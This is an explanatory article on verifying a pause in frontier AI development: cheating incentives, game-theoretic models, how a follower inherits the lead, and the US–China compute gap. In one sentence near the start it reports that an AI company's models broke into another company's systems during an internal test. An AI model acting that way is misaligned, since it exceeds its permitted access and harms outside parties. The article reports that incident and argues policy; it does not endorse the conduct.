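# Verifying a pause on frontier AI: the incentive to cheat, who inherits the lead, and what arms control teaches

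## What is a verified pause on frontier AI, and what does inheriting the lead mean?

A pause on frontier AI, sometimes called a moratorium, is an agreed, temporary stop to building stronger AI systems. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. People who favour a pause want to give researchers time to learn how to keep such systems under control, and governments and the public time to decide what to do about them. A pause is verified when each party can check that the others have stopped. Most of the difficulty is in this checking, because a party that secretly continues while its rivals stop may get ahead of them.

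A few companies build frontier AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, the next closest country. A company produces a model through a training run, a long computation in which a program adjusts itself to fit very large amounts of data. Training runs need compute, which the economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a company uses. Companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so a company could stop training altogether and its data centres might stay just as busy.

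### Who stops, and how far

In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops without a promise from anyone else to stop. There were several small cases in 2026. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in August after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had then disclosed a pause of several weeks in training its unreleased models. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

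In a mutual pause, two or more rivals agree to stop on the same terms, and each stops because the others do. Public argument often confuses this with a unilateral pause, in which one country stops alone. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical blog post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America must not stop alone. The opponent has a point. In Gan's model, a country that shows restraint alone is exposed to its rival, though both can be better off if both show restraint. But the same worry applies to a mutual pause if one side secretly cheats, because the other is then pausing alone without knowing it.

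A slowdown only limits the pace. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that a government could impose a pause by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. For a slowdown, it suggests a minimum of, say, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models stronger. Inspectors of a pause have to look for any frontier training, while inspectors of a slowdown have to measure these shares and, unless publication makes it unnecessary, distinguish safety research from research that makes models stronger.

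Some measures called pauses are really slowdowns. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. They came closest to agreeing on a ban on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as the amount used for OpenAI's GPT-4. Finke points out that even a limit below what companies commonly use will not stop progress, because better training data and algorithms will keep improving the models under it. A party could then move ahead without breaking the rules.

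### Arms control, detection and verification

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, helped found the literature on bargains between rivals who distrust each other. It argues that potential enemies can cooperate on arms control because the military relation between them is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2019). *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, puts the same idea in the language of game theory. Military preparations, and even war, are not zero-sum, because both sides may gain from making war less likely, limiting it if it comes, or cutting the costs and risks of preparing for it.

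On this view, arms control requires both sides to want to avoid some outcome more than they want the advantage they give up. Two countries that each want to lead in AI could meet that condition if both feared losing control of the systems they were rushing to build. They would not need to be friends or trust each other, but each would still need to know that the other was keeping the bargain. Arms control also need not mean disarmament, and the article leaves open whether it reduces armament at all.

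Verification is broader than detection, which means noticing a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) defines a verification mechanism as any tool or process that raises one party's confidence in another's compliance, usually by catching violations. Treaty monitors usually find no violations, and the parties then have to decide how much that should raise their confidence.

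Suppose a government initially puts the chance that its rival is cheating at one in five, and its monitors never raise a false alarm. If the monitors would catch half of all violations, a clean report lowers that estimate only to one in nine. If they would catch 95%, it lowers the estimate to about one in eighty. Both reports are clean, but only the second gives the government much reason to keep its own programme shut. Violations can also be detected by luck, through a defector or a careless photograph, but an agreement can't rely on that, so a verification regime adds measures such as declarations, inspections and a procedure for resolving false suspicions.

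### The Anthropic Institute's statement of June 2026

The phrase about inheriting the lead comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's own research body, and which was published on 4 June 2026. The paper is mainly about a change in how people build AI. Its last part covers possible responses to that change, including a pause.

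The change is a movement towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help, the successor does the same, and so on. Each model is a better researcher than the last, so progress speeds up until something, probably compute, limits it. This is why people think a small lead could matter so much. In ordinary technological competition, a rival six months behind stays roughly six months behind, and customers may hardly notice. If progress is accelerating, the same six-month lead becomes a larger and larger gap in capability. Gan's model illustrates this with numbers chosen for a scenario, not estimated from data. A developer running at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the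 second half about three. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind would still be short of the halfway mark when the leader finished.

Anthropic did not say that this had happened. Favaro and Clark wrote that it was not inevitable and that people at the company still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. They reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the length of tasks AI models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. They also reported an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer merged per day, though they said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said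 that more code written by AI showed a helpful technology and no great leap. Events since then have favoured Anthropic's reading. By September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

The statement sketches three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people still set the direction, or AI takes over the whole process. Anthropic thought the second was the most likely. A secret head start is worth little if progress stalls, since the cheater would reach the same limit only a few months before everyone else. It is worth most in the third future, where being early may decide who permanently has the strongest systems.

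Anthropic held that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. The company expected, but did not promise, that it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a slowdown but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

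Anthropic gave three reasons why verifying a pause would be hard. First, training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A silo is a large fixed structure with one purpose, whereas a training run is a computation inside a building that may have many other uses. Second, the inputs to training are general-purpose, and hardly anyone wants to ban chips, electricity and programmers the way a treaty can ban a class of missile. Third, the incentive to break the agreement in secret is "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. Anthropic also said that even detectability, which it called a lower standard than verifiability, was much harder to achieve here than with other technologies.

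A developer inherits the lead when it becomes the front-runner because those ahead of it stopped and it did not. It doesn't need to be better at research than the former leader or have more compute. Suppose American companies stop while seven months ahead and Chinese companies carry on. The gap narrows, and at some point the Chinese companies have the strongest models in the world. The same thing happens if the Chinese companies stop too but one of them continues in secret, except that the others may not find out until they have fallen behind. The leader can also cheat, and although it already has the lead and so inherits nothing, it may get so far ahead that the others can't catch up.

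Anthropic doubts the value of stopping alone for the same reason. It wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would only change who the front-runner is, without starting the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing. The company had already acted on this view. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that in February 2026 it dropped a pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop while competitors pressed ahead. The argument deserves some suspicion because it conveniently lets the company keep going, and Nolan notes that the June statement came a week after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public.

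One objection to the argument is that American restraint would also slow China. The AI Futures Project holds this view because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. If that is right, the follower would overtake a paused leader later than one would expect. The pauses of 2026 cannot settle the question because they lasted only weeks and covered only part of the companies' work.

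Anthropic left open what triggers a pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Other work partly answers these questions. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, proposes that when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the related work, the other developers are notified and pause too, and work resumes once certain conditions are met. How to lift a pause has had less attention. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for deciding that its goal had been met and ending it. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early. He suggests a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming. He also considers having a council of experts adjudicate, but notes that governments may weigh the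 risks differently from the council and may refuse to join an agreement that lets it overrule them. All three questions bear on cheating, since a party that does not know when a pause will end, or who will decide, has more reason to prepare for its collapse.

Anthropic wrote mostly about laboratories as the parties to a pause. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, observed that the word "China" never appears in the company's discussion, although no global pause is possible without Beijing. Companies can promise to stop, but inspecting sites in another country requires its government's consent.

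Two of Anthropic's claims matter most for whether a verified pause could work. One is that the incentive to cheat is unusually strong in AI. This holds only if a few months' advantage grows into a large one, a rival could hide the work for long enough, and the others could not catch up once they found out. Anthropic asserted the claim in a sentence and did not work through these conditions.

The other is that past treaties took too long to build to serve as a model. Anthropic granted that the world has verified agreements on complex technologies before, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but said that these regimes needed decades to build both infrastructure and trust, and that "We don't have that long." But *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, finds that checking AI development in data centres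 appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. That estimate covers infrastructure but not trust, which may take longer to build. It is unclear, though, how much trust a treaty needs before inspections begin, since inspections are meant to spare the parties from having to take each other's word.

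## Why would a country or company keep going in secret?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to analyze the incentive that Anthropic called enormous. If two countries have agreed to pause, each decides in private whether to keep its word, without seeing what the other has decided.

Either country faces four possible outcomes. Both countries may pause, which Gan labels C, for cooperation. The country may advance while its rival pauses and never responds, which is an unanswered breakout (T, for temptation). Both may advance, turning the pause into an open race (R). Or the country may pause while its rival advances (S, from what game theorists call the sucker's payoff).

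### A worked example

Gan calculates a country's payoff from each outcome by multiplying what it would have if no catastrophe happened by the chance that none does, then subtracting its costs. Survival is worth Y = 1, and strategic control is worth another Z = 4. A country that advances while the other pauses gets all of the control, and if both pause or both advance, each can expect half. The chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if both pause (p₀), 0.2 if one advances (p₁) and 0.4 if both do (p₂). Developing AI costs c = 0.8 and pausing costs d = 0.2.

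| Outcome for one country | Formula | With the numbers | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | (1 − p₀)(Y + ½Z) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances, the rival pauses (T) | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (R) | (1 − p₂)(Y + ½Z) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses, the rival advances (S) | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The argument that follows depends only on the order of the payoffs, T > C > R > S.

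If the rival pauses, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing too and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is the dominant choice because it is better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept silent.

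A country in this position has two motives for cheating, ambition and fear. It gains more by racing while its rival pauses (T) than it does if both pause (C). And if it suspects its rival of cheating, it would rather race too (R) than pause alone (S).

Fear stops working this way if an open race is dangerous enough. With Gan's numbers, racing after a rival's breakout recovers a half share of control, worth 1.2 after allowing for catastrophe, but adds 0.8 in spending and risk. If the risk in an open race rose from 40% to more than about 53%, and nothing else changed, the country would do better to keep waiting, and the cheater could expect no response. In a harsher scenario, where a race carries an 80% risk, Gan similarly finds that early in the pause the leader's threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout.

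### When both sides would rather stop

T is 5 × (1 − p₁) − 0.8, where p₁ is the risk that a lone secret programme ends in catastrophe. With the other inputs unchanged, T falls as p₁ rises, and at 34% it reaches 2.5, the same as C. Gan does not run this case; the threshold is a new calculation from the paper's formulas. When a two-sided race carries a 40% risk, the model allows p₁ to be at most 40%. Between 34% and 40%, the order becomes C > T > R > S, and the only remaining reason to cheat is fear that the other side will.

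Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to go after a rabbit will do the same. Likewise, each country would stop if it trusted the other to stop, and would race if it did not. Even at a risk of 40%, where the case for stopping is best, a country with these payoffs should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too. At a risk just above 34%, it should pause only if it is almost certain that its rival will.

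In a stag hunt, inspectors therefore need to reassure each country that its rival has stopped. Reassurance alone does not work in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that knows its rival has stopped still gains by advancing, and only the prospect of being caught can deter it.

People disagree about which game describes the AI race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives the risk of catastrophe above which the game becomes a stag hunt. That threshold is 1/(1 + k), where catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, both compared with a mutual pause. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. In Gan's example, a successful breakout is worth 1.7 more than a mutual pause and a catastrophe 3.3 less, so k is about 1.9 and the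 threshold is 34%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, and how bad it would be compared with how good winning would be. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. The race would be a stag hunt for them if they also thought catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

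*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the racers' own premises that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then racing for it also risks great-power war and loss of control of the systems. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, leaves open which of the two games the countries are playing. In its model, two countries each choose between a careful and a hurried path. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2, and hurrying against a careful rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from a half to three quarters. Hurrying then gains a quarter of the difference of 8, which is 2. If the expected harm from hurried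 development is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, mutual care is also stable.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in capability between the two states and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about who is likely to win, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while its rival kept racing only if losing control were at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. The 1.6 figure is probably too low for a complete halt, because a state that pauses in this model can still win the race, only more slowly.

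When the gap is wide, the model has another outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. No amount of trust would prevent this, because the laggard already knows the leader would pause whatever it did.

### Why the least worried party is the likeliest to cheat

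Real governments and companies disagree about the danger, but most of these models give both sides the same view of it. Suppose one government puts the risk of a lone programme at 38% and its rival puts it at 20%. With Gan's other numbers, the worried government would keep to a pause it trusted, while its rival would gain 0.7 by cheating. If the worried government knows its rival's opinion, it has good reason not to trust the pause, and it too would rather race than wait.

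A party that thinks every kind of AI risk is overstated is even harder to keep in a pause. Halving all three of Gan's probabilities raises the gain from an unanswered breakout from 0.7 to 1.05, and lowers the loss from a breakout that only restarts the race from 1.5 to 1.05. The sceptic therefore has more reason to cheat and less to fear from discovery. The least worried member limits how stable a pause can be, and that member may also be the least careful with what it builds.

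Some parties may not want a mutual pause. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that a party prefers an open race to a mutual pause if losing is less bad than winning is good and the risk of catastrophe is very low. Such a party might still sign, because signing could get the others to stop.

Being behind also makes a party readier to gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. In any single round, the unsafe choice had the higher payoff. Over a whole game, two players who always chose it could expect a payoff of 68 before counting the risk of losing everything, against 59 for two who always played safe, so racing together was worse once that risk passed about 13%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the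 Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), however, a laggard holds back a risky technology until it has caught up, unless it is both very hostile to the leader and quite capable.

### What earlier race models found about secrecy and numbers

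The older models cover how much safety rivals give up to finish first, and what difference it makes if the rivals can see each other. They do not include a pause that someone could break.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team draws a level of capability at random and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. Suppose there are two teams, each of which thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, and that capability ranges from 0 to 2 and safety from 0 to 1. The model's formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With five teams, the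 risks in the same three cases are 60%, 67% and 67%.

More competitors usually mean more danger, but when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk by making a highly capable winner more likely. More participants also make it less likely that everyone will keep to a pause. If five laboratories are each 90% likely to keep their word, independently of one another, the chance that all five do is 59%.

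Information does harm in this model because a team that sees a rival close behind has more to gain from cutting safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that whether information does harm depends on how reliably a small lead turns into victory. Open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, but safer when luck matters a lot, because a team that can see it is far behind competes less.

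The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm of private knowledge. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A mistaken belief that a rival was cheating on an AI pause could likewise lead a country to keep building out of fear alone.

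Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can then make their own restraint depend on what the other does. The Armstrong model is therefore not a reason for rivals to keep each other in the dark during a pause. Each needs to know whether the other is training new models. Knowing how good the other's existing models are is a separate matter, and might do harm if it showed two hostile rivals that they were nearly level.

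### States, companies and secret state programmes

States fear defeat as much as they want to win. In an essay for Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib write that the winner of an AI race would gain unassailable military dominance, and that the country in second place could be annihilated if war then broke out. The strength of this fear depends on the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would not have taken the same risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Roussel and colleagues also note that a ruling party facing an election may choose what helps it now over what serves the country later.

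Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. This is a good argument against racing openly but a weaker one against racing in secret, since opponents do not respond to what they have not noticed.

For a company, the incentive is mostly commercial. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. A company cannot openly sell a model it was not supposed to build, but it can use the model internally to speed up its research or improve the products it may still sell, and have a stronger one ready when the pause ends. It also has to hide the work from its own government and keep its staff quiet, so a company acting alone seems less likely to cheat than a state. Its leaders may also have personal reasons. One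 reader commenting on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* suggests that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely.

A government running a secret programme avoids most of the problems a company faces. It is responsible for enforcing the pause it is breaking, and its military or intelligence services can use a model without selling it to anyone. It could shut down its companies' training runs, invite outsiders to check that they had stopped, and continue training elsewhere.

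South Africa's nuclear programme shows how a country can gain from secrecy. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the country put secrecy ahead of speed from 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Other governments were suspicious, and the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but they did not know how far the programme had got. South Africa's rivals did not start programmes of their own, and the international response stayed moderate. In the game's terms, South Africa kept something close to T for a decade because nobody knew enough to turn it into R. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out.

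### Is the temptation special to AI?

Cheating on an AI pause can be cheap because the inputs are general-purpose. A country that already owns data centres for permitted work does not have to build a separate industry to break the pause. In Gan's formula, every 0.1 cut from the cost of development adds 0.1 to T. Biology has the same problem, since laboratories that study diseases can also make weapons. General-purpose inputs affect how easily a programme can be hidden more than they affect the desire to have one.

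AI differs more sharply from nuclear weapons in its commercial value, since no company sold nuclear weapons to the public. A pause on AI withholds products that people want, which raises the cost of pausing. In Gan's example, where that cost is 0.2, the risk of catastrophe from a lone programme must reach 34% before both sides prefer to stop. If the cost were 0.7, the risk would have to reach 44%. But lost revenue is mostly a reason to leave the pause openly, since a company has to sell its products publicly to earn it.

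Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities and bases, more powerful bombs add little, but the value of more capable AI has no obvious ceiling and might keep rising. Increasing the value of control in Gan's example from 4 to 10 raises the threshold for a stag hunt from 34% to 45%. The threshold never passes 55%, however valuable control becomes, because the half share under a mutual pause becomes more valuable too. A programme that keeps building more capable systems is also likely to become more dangerous, which lowers T again.

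AI that speeds up AI research does the most to strengthen the temptation to continue in secret. It could make a small lead decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They see a similar change in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and they spent heavily on it.

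A decisive race also weakens the usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate because each can punish the other's cheating later. Abraham and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thought in most work, may arrive only once and end the game. If it is unlikely to arrive in any given round, there is time to punish cheating, and restraint can last as long as it benefits the rivals more than racing each other would. If it could arrive in the next round, a cheater may never be punished. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges an agreement by how little it raises the first defector's chance of winning. A secret programme's chance depends on how quickly it can catch up with and pass a leader that has stopped.

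## How does the lead pass to whoever keeps going?

A follower progresses partly through research its own staff do on its own compute, and partly through diffusion. Diffusion is the passing of knowledge from leader to follower through papers, released models, staff who change jobs, copying and theft. It can help a follower catch up with a leader that has stopped, but the follower needs its own research to get further. How fast it can overtake the leader therefore depends mostly on the mix of the two.

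The raw lead is the number of months the follower trails while both sides keep working. The catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that America's raw lead over China is about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

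### Why copying slows down near a stopped leader

Once the leader stops advancing, the follower has only a fixed stock of existing advances left to copy. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a constant share, δ, of the remaining gap each month, and that the follower's own research adds a constant amount, a. When the gap is G, the follower therefore advances by a + δG per month.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, so dG/dt = −(a + δG), and after t months it is

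G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives e^(δT*) = 1 + δG₀/a, and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time T* by the raw lead gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, this ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress, or about 80%.

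The table applies the formula to that case, with the gap at the halt set to 100.

| Months since the halt | Gap left | Closed per month by diffusion | Closed per month by own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Almost a third of the gap remains after six months, when we would expect the follower to have caught up based on the raw lead alone. By the time the follower passes the leader, it is moving at about a fifth of its starting speed.

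A follower that copies nothing is not delayed in this way. It closes 16.7 units every month and draws level after six months, which equals the leader's raw lead. Gan's full model also assumes that compute keeps growing and that better models speed up research. In that model, a follower needs half the leader's compute to keep pace through its own research, and such a follower also draws level after six months. A follower with as much compute as the leader takes only 4.4 months. Two rivals that are equally far behind can therefore take different amounts of time to catch a leader that stops.

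Gan assumes, rather than shows, that China would need a year to catch up. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offers it as a judgement, and Gan worked backwards from it to the share of China's progress that diffusion must supply. With the same year, that share would have to be 94% if the raw lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. Nobody has measured the share directly. If China stays six months behind with less copying than Gan supposes, it would catch up sooner, in 9.1 months if diffusion supplies 61% of its progress and in 7.6 months if it supplies 41%.

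The formula also treats diffusion as a steady flow, but someone who steals a finished model closes the gap that day. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against other states, and that racing to superhuman AI could therefore put it in China's hands right after an American company builds it. It suggests that slowing down while quickly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead.

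### How slowly can a leader go and stay ahead?

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps giving the follower new things to copy, but it also keeps moving. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap changes by ν − a − δG each month and drifts towards a resting level of

G* = (ν − a)/δ.

To stay ahead, the leader only has to do research at least as fast (ν) as the follower does on its own (a). The follower also gains from diffusion, but that gain disappears as the two draw level, so it never closes the gap completely. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its goal first.

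In the worked case, that means about a fifth of the leader's former speed. At half speed, the leader would stay ahead indefinitely, but the gap would shrink towards 37% of its original size. The time a follower would need to catch up if the leader later stopped completely would fall from 12 months towards seven. At a tenth of its former speed, the leader would lose its lead after about 16 months.

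A leader may need very little compute to keep its lead. Gan assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so a deep cut in compute slows progress proportionally less. In his calibration, a leader that normally spends 50% of its compute on making models stronger can keep its lead with about 0.86%. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown leaves 5% for stronger models, which is well above the threshold, though in Gan's simulation of a similar policy the catch-up time drops as low as 4.5 months.

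These thresholds are low only if the follower is weak on its own. If the follower had half the leader's compute and copied nothing, Gan's condition would require the leader to keep spending 25% of its compute on stronger models, which is half its normal share.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and data centres, combines model test results into a single index of capability. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this finding is consistent with a narrower gap between the two countries, although it compares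 open and closed models rather than countries.

By other measures, the gap looks smaller. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

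These percentages can't be put into Gan's formula, which takes months as its input. When two models both score near the top of a test, only a few points may separate them even if one arrived half a year later. The comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may be using stronger ones internally. A model can also lose a high rank quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July and ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

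China is much further behind in compute than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. In November 2026 it put the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest by that measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick, and draws 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so Horinger uses about 18% as much power to provide 7% as much computing capacity.

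Horinger is projected to grow from 19,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to 141,000 in early 2028. But Epoch AI found that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028. Chips are the bottleneck. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

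This looks like a country that depends heavily on copying, as Gan assumes, but his calibration may overstate this dependence. It gives the follower only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, which is 13% of the leader's pace. On Epoch's estimates, China has about a seventh of America's compute, which would support research at 37% of the American pace under Gan's assumption about returns. His results for followers of different strengths suggest that the catch-up time would then be about eight months. This is only a rough check, because national totals include compute that serves customers and neither country pools its compute in one laboratory. Still, it suggests that a year is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

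### Distillation and the chip rule

The most disputed way for the lead to spread is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

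Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models to make up for the shortage of chips. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. One unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Chinese defence and the American accusation can both be true, since a standard technique can still carry a great deal of knowledge from one country to another. The amount matters for a pause, and the officials' competing accounts don't settle it.

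Distillation would continue for a while after the leader stopped. If a pause let companies go on serving customers, anyone could still train a model on the answers. But the models giving those answers would no longer improve, which is the situation Gan's fading term describes.

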